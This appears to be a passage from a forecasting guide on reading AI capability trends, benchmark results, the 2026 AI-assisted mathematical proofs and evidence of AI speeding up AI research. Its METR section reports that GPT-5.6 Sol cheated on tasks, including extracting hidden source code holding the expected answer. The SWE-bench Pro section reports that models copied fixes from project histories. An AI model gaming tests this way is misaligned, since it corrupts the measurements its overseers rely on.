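Several years of data can support firmer conclusions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a break in the trend of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code.

They fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. A third had a single bend, placed where the data best supported it. The other five accelerated smoothly, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic upturn to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

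A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the results of the next six months, recorded the error, then added one more observation and repeated these steps. This method, called expanding-window cross-validation, resembles what a forecaster has to do. They then checked whether the result depended on particular observations by dropping each one, or each block of a tenth of the data, and ranking the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns counted as one of the best.

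Three of the four measures had sped up compared with a single trend line from 2023 onwards. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted those three measures best. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their line was about two to three times as steep. The result held when the researchers filled in daily values between releases, which they did because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

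Several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two straight lines, so the study does not establish exactly how fast progress is now or whether it is still speeding up. The two lines imply that the pace changed once, in 2024, and has been constant since, while a hyperbola implies that the pace keeps rising.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's data up to December 2025. Their scores are almost identical, but their forecasts differ widely. One curve levels off, and on it AI almost never reaches a one-month horizon, while an equal mix of two accelerating curves gives an average date of April 2031 for a horizon of 125 years. A METR researcher objected that data going back to 2019 would count against some of the curves, but the scores were still close after the author added those data. However, the scores come from leaving out single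 results, so they measure how well a curve fills gaps in past data. Epoch AI's method tests forecasting better, but its windows of at most a year are short compared with the dates in dispute.

A single straight line did best on WeirdML V2. Models taking that benchmark get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

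Epoch AI limits its finding to tasks whose answers are easy to check. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Companies can use those checks to train models directly on such tasks with reinforcement learning, so progress there may be faster than on work that only a person can judge. A forecaster should therefore be more confident in applying the faster rate to coding than to a milestone such as the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which also requires research taste.

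### Three doubling times from one series

METR's own estimate of the doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. It also changed when METR introduced a larger collection of tasks in January 2026:

| Trend starts in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Ten more doublings would take about 5.4 years at the slowest of these rates and 2.4 years at the fastest. If the rate changed in 2024, earlier data are little help in estimating the current rate, and a forecaster should prefer the 89-day doubling time. But that estimate uses the fewest models, and anyone who picks the starting date after looking at the graph will tend to pick the one that makes the change look largest.

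METR's new tasks made the trend steeper, without any new model. The measured time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR considers the new collection better but thinks its tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

In March METR also corrected a mistake in its statistics. Its fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, so each model's success rate seemed to fall too gradually as tasks got longer. That raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which exaggerated the trend. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

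Other reasonable choices would lower them further:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Different curves for success against task length | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Only tasks that METR has not published | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, little change for most others |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | About 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

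The fit can also give a model a shorter horizon when its performance improves. When the analyst refitted the curve as if Claude Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the standard curve slope more gently, and a gentler curve stays above 50% for longer tasks.

Most of these choices affect the newest models more than older ones, so the errors change the trend's slope as well as scattering points around it. But the change in slope is too small to explain the difference between doubling times of 89 and 196 days. Over two years at the faster pace, horizons double about eight times. Cutting the last horizon by 20% removes a third of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days. Cutting it by 60% lengthens the doubling time to about 106 days. The break around 2024 therefore looks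 real. Whether Claude Opus 4.6 was above the newer trend is much less clear, because a single point can easily be off by half a doubling.

The 80% horizon provides a partial check on the 50% horizon. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January revision, put the recent doubling time at about three and a half months. Readers replied that the 80% horizons of recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, lay close to a straight line with roughly the older slope. Because the two horizons had previously risen together, some of them suspected that noise had inflated the newest 50% figures. One of the main researchers behind the original measurements, writing for METR (2026), likewise thought that many people overstated the measurements' precision.

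### Did Claude Mythos Preview start a new trend?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, forecasters had to decide whether a second break in the trend had begun. The model scored about 161 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, up from about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. On the previous trend, an eight-point gain would have taken about six months.

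Anthropic tested for a break in the trend by fitting one line before a chosen model and another after it. The later line was 1.86 times as steep as the earlier one with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and about 4.3 times as steep with the break at Claude Opus 4.6. The higher figure hardly shows a trend, because the later line runs through just two points. Anthropic also noted that few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model precisely, and that it did not know whether the trend would continue.

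*Over eight months of progress in two* considered what would happen if AI's 50% time horizon doubled every month. The horizon would grow from 87 hours in April to more than five working years by the end of 2026. The author thought this unlikely and concluded that Mythos was probably an outlier. The calculation shows how much a forecast can change when someone extrapolates a new trend from one high data point.

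In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought the most plausible explanations were that the result was a fluke or that Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of computing power, which it could not keep increasing at the same rate. He gave less weight to the possibilities that AI had learned general skills for long tasks or was already making Anthropic's researchers much faster. He also cited an estimate that Mythos was on trend on the public ECI, but a reader pointed out that this estimate was converted from Anthropic's own scores, so it was not an independent measurement. The jump was clearly large in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos about seven months ahead of trend.

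Nobody could have settled this argument in April, because a single high point fits both a one-off step followed by the old rate and a lasting increase in the rate. METR's measurements could not settle it either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Mythos in May, with a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

The first new result slightly favoured the sceptics. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos and scored only 1.0 point above the old AECI line, compared with 5.8 for Mythos. But nine days is far too short for two trends to separate, and Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's strongest model.

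Later models gave better evidence. The Indian Express reported that METR's November investigation found Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz argued in thezvi that these unreleased models ruled out a single step at Mythos with no change of rate afterwards, an explanation that the public models alone still allowed.

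The two explanations predict different enough growth over that period for such data to help tell them apart. The old trend was about 13.6 points a year. In the six months after Mythos, growth at the old rate would have added about 7 points, while growth at 1.9 times that rate would have added about 13. The difference of about 6 points is as large as Mythos's original lead over the old trend line.

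Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's broader estimate, which allows for doubts about what the index measures, is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The index consists of easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate the real change, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but he had access that readers lack.

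A forecaster should now think a lasting acceleration at Anthropic is considerably more likely than a one-off step. She should be less sure that other companies have sped up as much, because METR examined only one company. ("News that AI is speeding up AI research" discusses how much of the acceleration came from AI itself.) It was reasonable to call Mythos an outlier in April, when there was only one data point, as long as people were willing to change their minds when more models arrived.

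### OpenAI's pretraining series

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and published in November 2026, gives a series of measurements that does not depend on benchmarks. It uses log-perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, so lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, this means the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

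These scores are for base models, which have learned to predict a large body of text, a stage called pretraining, but have had no further training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI tests them on the same snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The series therefore avoids two of the problems with time horizons, because nobody has to estimate how long a task takes a person and no model runs out of hard tasks.

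thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. The flat period includes 2024, when progress on Epoch AI's measures sped up. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, best explains that speed-up. It makes a model far more capable without changing its perplexity, so perplexity scores don't reflect it.

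Part of the flat stretch could also be an artifact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, around GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produces fewer and longer tokens, each is harder to predict, and a series that isn't corrected for this would understate progress. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, suspected that the graph's shape came from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but acknowledged that there was little test data. Perplexity also has an unknown lower limit, since nobody can predict code perfectly. Near that limit, progress would appear to slow even if each small improvement in perplexity brought a large increase in ability.

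The series is a cleaner measure of pretraining than the benchmarks are, but not of AI progress as a whole. It is mainly useful to forecasters as a check on the benchmarks, because it has different weaknesses. Pachocki describes a "steep acceleration in 2026", which he attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. His account is some evidence that the change extends beyond Anthropic and beyond benchmark scores. Forecasters can also, in principle, use the series to compare companies. For example, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test with the same tokenizer and reported 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

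### Splitting belief before the data decide

While the data cannot decide between the old trend and a new one, a forecaster can divide her belief as follows:

1. **Start with how often the trend has broken.** METR's series has one clear break in about seven years, which suggests about a 15% chance per year. She can start higher if she has a reason to expect a break, but she should choose the number before looking at the new result.
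2. **Count ordinary results as well as the striking one.** If ten models a year come out on an unchanged trend, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will land 1.5 standard deviations or more above the line.
3. **Update with the likelihood ratio for the time elapsed,** reduced for shared errors. If a one-off step could also explain the result, she should give it its own share of the probability.
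4. **Keep both trends in the forecast,** weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the forecaster comparing the two earlier doubling times starts with a 15% probability on the fast one. After six months, a result lands one doubling above the slow line. The likelihood ratio is 1.5:1 in favor of the fast trend, so she moves to 21%. At twelve months, another result lands on the fast line, and she moves to 38%. If a third result lands on the fast line at 24 months, and the errors are independent, she reaches 94%. Declaring a new trend after the first result would have been right in this case, but forecasters who did so on similar evidence would be wrong about four times in five.

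If a forecaster gives the faster trend a 38% chance, blending the two rates produces a doubling time of about five and a half months, which would put a milestone ten doublings away at four and a half years. Neither trend predicts that date. Someone who needs four years to prepare would conclude that she had enough time, despite a 38% chance of the trend that reaches the milestone in three years and four months.

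## News of new models and benchmark results

Forecasters build trends out of single results, and in most weeks the news is one such result: a company releases a model and announces a record score. Before estimating a likelihood ratio for it, a forecaster can ask seven questions:

1. Who measured the result?
2. Did earlier models face the same tasks under the same conditions?
3. How many attempts did it take, and what did they cost?
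4. Are the problems sound, and could the model have seen the answers?
5. How close is the score to the highest one the test can measure?
6. What did people expect by that date?
7. Does the milestone in the forecast depend on this skill?

She should ask them in this order, because she can't tell whether a score is surprising until she knows what it measures.

### Who measured it

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. Finding such papers is useful, but it is poor evidence that AI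 can do new mathematics.

Claims from people selling something need the same caution. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark when run with its product. The model's official score is 30.16%. Until somebody else repeats the test, forecasters should treat the higher figure as unconfirmed, because such reports often turn out to be wrong or to mean something else.

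Outside testers are not always fully independent either. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement before the model's release, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but asks readers not to mistake the arrangement for formal oversight.

### The same tasks and the same harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people need. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On the same day, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

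The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. Three of the six settings that ARC Prize tested show how much this matters:

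| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The 62.7% is the score to use in a trend, because ARC Prize had also measured earlier models on the Standard harness. Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness, which makes a gain of 55 percentage points look like one of 92. TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake.

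OpenAI has a reasonable case for the higher score. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as a game went on. When they turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Customers get those settings, so the 99.9% score is the better measure of whether today's AI can learn an unfamiliar game.

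A forecaster who prefers the adapter scores can track them in a second series, as long as she keeps the two series separate. The closest thing to an earlier point in that second series is Sol's 38.3%. Astra's 99.9% is about 62 points higher, although Sol played the public games and Astra played games that ARC Prize keeps mostly private. Both comparisons therefore suggest a very large jump from Sol to Astra, of roughly 55 to 60 points.

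### Attempts and cost

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke in on all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168.

One success in twelve attempts would have shown that the attack was possible, but not that an attacker could count on it. Twelve out of twelve is much stronger evidence, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect run.

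The price affects who can use a skill. Almost anyone can afford $168, whereas OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing power for the mathematical problems discussed below, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. A high price is less reason to ignore a result when forecasting several years ahead, because prices tend to fall. GPT-6 Astra, released months before GPT-6.2 Astra, also solved Zero Energy in every run it finished, but took longer and cost more.

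### Faulty problems and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software bugs, each with hidden tests that a model's fix must pass. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, which looked like a slowdown. OpenAI then asked engineers to review the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least 59.4% of these had serious flaws. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the problem never mentioned.

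That makes about 82 bad problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every fair problem and none of the unfair ones would score about 84%. The apparent slowdown happened at least partly because models were running out of solvable problems. No model could have reached the 88% that survey respondents forecast for the end of 2025 without passing some unfair tests, so their forecast may have been less overoptimistic about coding than it seemed.

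Models still passed some of these problems because they had seen the answers. The bugs come from public projects, and all three models that OpenAI probed, each from a different company, could reproduce fixes or problem descriptions word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. Unfair problems thus lowered the old scores while leaked answers raised them, and nobody can say exactly by how much.

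OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Most of the broken tasks have tests that reject correct solutions, but some have tests so lenient that incomplete fixes pass. A model that solved every sound task and passed the lenient ones would score about 75%, so 80.3% is suspiciously high.

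Some models had looked up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because models copied fixes from the projects' stored histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, describes an experiment by the coding company Cursor in which Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% once it could no longer reach the histories or the open web. But 73% is far above 23.3%, so a large part of the increase was probably real.

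When a benchmark is discredited, a forecaster should correct the updates she based on it, because ignoring only its future results would leave the old mistake in her forecast. Suppose the rise in SWE-bench Pro scores had seemed to her three times as likely if AI coding was speeding up than if it wasn't, so she raised her probability of a speedup from 20% to 43%. If she now thinks the ratio was only 1.3:1, she should return to 25%.

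### A score beyond the end of the scale

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how little a measurement can be worth when a model reaches the limits of a test. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% time horizon therefore depends on how METR counts these attempts:

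| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the choice of rule changes the result by a year and a half of progress. Leaving out the cheating doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

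Suppose a forecaster is comparing two trends whose predictions for Sol's horizon differ by one doubling, and she assumes the scoring uncertainty has a standard deviation of two doublings. Even a result exactly on the faster trend has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.13:1, which would raise her probability for that trend from 20% to 22%. She can reasonably leave her forecast unchanged. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, and relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The cheating matters more for a forecast of how often AI systems will break their instructions.

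### Expectations and bottlenecks

Forecasters may learn nothing new from a sound result. When METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes, it called the model's progress on-trend, so a forecaster who already expected the trend to continue had no reason to update. By contrast, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it. But GPT-6 Astra also solved it and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so the surprising advance came between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Someone who had already updated on GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability should not repeat the whole update for GPT-6.2 Astra.

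A forecaster also has to ask whether a lack of the measured skill is holding back the milestone she is forecasting. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from the organization's own work and found that none met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). If she is forecasting when AI will do ordinary office work, another point on the ECI is weaker evidence than one model meeting that standard.

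In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that models are still improving exponentially on some tasks but do worse when a task calls for judgment. When asked to design new tests for AI, the models produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful. A record in coding is therefore weaker evidence about the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) than about the Automated Coder (AC).

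### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Among recent developments, AI-assisted mathematics is the hardest to judge with these checks, because the results were astonishing and their consequences are unclear. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 further papers. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

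The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, except some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros are the inputs at which the function equals zero, and they determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. One of OpenAI's October papers had already shown that the real parts lie within 3/8 of 1/2, again leaving aside the well-understood zeros. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that this weaker result had most of the implications for number theory that a full proof would have. Alpöge's proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions.

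Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. A result can pass this check and still be wrong if the code proves a different statement from the intended one or the checking software has a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, addresses both problems. Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem matched the expert-vetted statement already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these programs have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof.

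Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, separately confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. A forecaster can treat the Riemann hypothesis as proved. The Clay Institute still listed it as unsolved on 22 November because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance before it considers a prize.

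She should be more careful with results that lack such a check. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that OpenAI had to correct or withdraw some of its October papers. Aaronson knew of several retractions of AI results without Lean certificates, but none of results with them. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a stronger Navier–Stokes result, but had not yet published a numerical certificate it depends on.

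### How much was Claude's work

Alpöge's account is the main evidence. He chose the approach by combining two ideas in a simplified setting and finding the analogous setting for the full problem. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a long chain of transformations at the centre of the argument. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* adds that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that he warned his summary of them "might make zero sense".

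The proof shows what a leading model can do when an expert chooses the direction, but not that a model could have done this alone. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse in The New York Times, as quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, and nobody outside the company has published a reconstruction of who contributed what.

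On the same day Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician in Rome, released a draft proof of more than 900 pages that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Its approach is completely different from Alpöge's. Masullo says the draft is not fit for submission, but his former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, called it credible and without major gaps. If it holds up, a person could solve the problem without AI in 2026, and Alpöge's proof is weaker evidence that AI can do mathematics that people cannot. Alpöge's proof would still be strong evidence about speed, because its timeline runs for about six weeks, starting from a result OpenAI had announced on 6 October.

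### What people had expected

Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* collects several earlier forecasts. The Metaculus forecast was in the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the announcement, though some users had probably not revised their entries for months. Five weeks before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* adds that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. A few people were less surprised, including one who had bet at even odds on a proof by the end of 2026.

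The proof is better evidence than most of the earlier ones because, as Mowshowitz points out, the Riemann Hypothesis was the problem people most often named in advance as a warning sign. OpenAI's 700 papers, by contrast, are hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the model tried.

Forecasters can update too much even on a very surprising result. Another Millennium problem, P versus NP, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. On prediction markets, the chance of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week. Someone who had agreed with the 5% estimate and thought a Riemann proof in 2026 was 10% likely could justify at most 5% ÷ 10%, or 50%, and only if she had been certain that P versus NP would not be resolved by then unless the Riemann Hypothesis was proved first. A trader who had given the Riemann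 proof a 2% chance could go higher. Mowshowitz called the new estimate an overreaction, but he thought the old one had been too low.

He barely changed his views, because he had already updated on the earlier mathematical results. Forecasters who had ignored those results needed to update more in November.

### Mathematics, AI research and other work

Forecasters should expect AI to help solve other famous mathematical problems much sooner than they did in the summer, at least where Lean can check the answer. They have less reason to expect AI to explain those answers. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all". James Maynard of Oxford thought the proof could rank among the greatest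 results in the field once people understand it.

The proof's length is a weak reason to think that nobody will ever understand it. Alpöge first said that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. Mowshowitz wrote in his next weekly newsletter that Anthropic had already used Claude to cut the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

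The implications for AI research depend on how far the skill carries over to other tasks. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including making AI better at building AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but comes from a process that might get there. He is partly right, since a computer can check whether new code trains a model faster, just as it can check a proof, but it cannot quickly check whether a research direction is worth a year's work.

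A hypothetical forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will keep advancing very fast on checkable work, and a 50% chance that this ability carries over to research judgment. She thinks SAR by the end of 2028 requires both, so she gives it 20%. If the Riemann proof is five times as likely with very fast progress on checkable work as without it, her 40% rises to 77% and her forecast for SAR rises to 38%. The proof is about equally likely whether or not the ability carries over, so her 50% shouldn't change. However many more theorems AI proves, her forecast for SAR cannot pass 50% unless she also gets evidence about judgment. METR's finding that no AI-designed test was useful is such evidence, and if it halves the odds that the ability carries over, her forecast falls from 38% to 26%.

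The case for updating forecasts of general automation is even weaker. Understanding AI suggests that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems but still struggle to plan a wedding. Hong's results fit that description, since the models with the highest ECI scores still fell short on ordinary research and office tasks. The proof raises the chance that AI will soon automate other work that can be checked easily and reliably, such as some kinds of software engineering. It provides little evidence about jobs in which people disagree about what a good result looks like.

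### When a first deserves a large update

An AI doing something for the first time does not in itself justify a large update. For example, forecasts had been moving towards gold-level performance at the Olympiad for years before models reached it in 2025. A first matters most when a leading view implied that it was impossible or a long way off, because forecasters should then trust that view much less.

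Tao had said that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis needed something beyond current AI. Suppose a reader was 80% confident in a view of this kind, and that an AI-assisted proof by the end of 2026 had a 1% chance under that view and a 15% chance under the rival view. After the proof, her confidence should fall to about 21%. She may still hold the narrower view that AI cannot do this without an expert choosing the approach, but she should write down what result would refute it.

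ARC Prize was similarly surprised. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected that even an AI able to solve the games would need many more moves than people. On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human on 96% of levels. Anyone who used the expected gap to argue that machines learn much less efficiently than people should now be less sure of it, at least for small games with fixed rules. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that an AI is AGI.

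Other sceptical views did not rule out a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by AI. Naam, for instance, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do on messy real-world tasks, and the proof gives little reason to abandon that view. Strong evidence against it would have to come from such tasks, for example if METR's researchers started using tests that an AI had designed.

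## News that AI is speeding up AI research

News that AI is speeding up AI research can move a forecast much further than a new proof or a record score, because it bears on how fast AI will improve from now on, while a proof or score shows what AI can do today. It can even matter more than an ordinary trend break. Suppose a milestone is four years away at the old pace. An ordinary trend break that permanently doubles the pace cuts the wait to two years. If better AI caused the doubling, and the pace keeps doubling every year, the wait falls to about 15 months.

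AI may create a feedback loop in which it speeds up research and the research produces AI that speeds it up more. The loop can weaken if easy ideas run out or experiments need more computing power than a company has. A forecaster has to judge whether progress has sped up, how much of the change AI caused, and whether AI's contribution will keep growing. The number in most headlines doesn't directly establish any of these.

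### Four measures of automation

Four different numbers appear in this kind of news, and people often treat one as if it were another. The figures for Anthropic show how far apart they can be in the same year:

| Measure | What it counts | Figure for Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Code of any difficulty or importance | Over 80% of merged code in May |
| Self-reported uplift | Employees' guesses at how many times more they get done with AI | 4x for coding in April, about 12x for work in general in October |
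| Share of research work that AI leads | Work that AI carries out under human supervision | Under 1% in February, 26% in August |
| AI-attributable acceleration | How much AI's own contribution raises the overall pace of AI progress | Roughly 1.7x in the autumn |

Anthropic itself published the figures in the first and third rows. The second row comes from an internal survey and informal polls, and the fourth is the AI Futures Project's interpretation of METR's November report.

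The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of speed, since AI may be writing the easiest code, or code that nobody would have bothered to write before. The amount of code is a little more informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that its engineers ship eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several models to estimate how much this would increase a researcher's total output, or uplift. Every model gave an uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone, assuming each line is as good and as concise as before.

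A simple version of this reasoning uses a common economic formula, in which output is the product of several inputs, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If coding has a power of one third, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^(1/3), or 2. If half of the code is padding, output is multiplied by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Other people at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and his conclusion.

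Self-reported speedups depend on what the survey asks. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. The two can differ because AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth much. Also in May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and judged that the staff survey it relied on was weak evidence. The sample was small, the answer options and framing were poor, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

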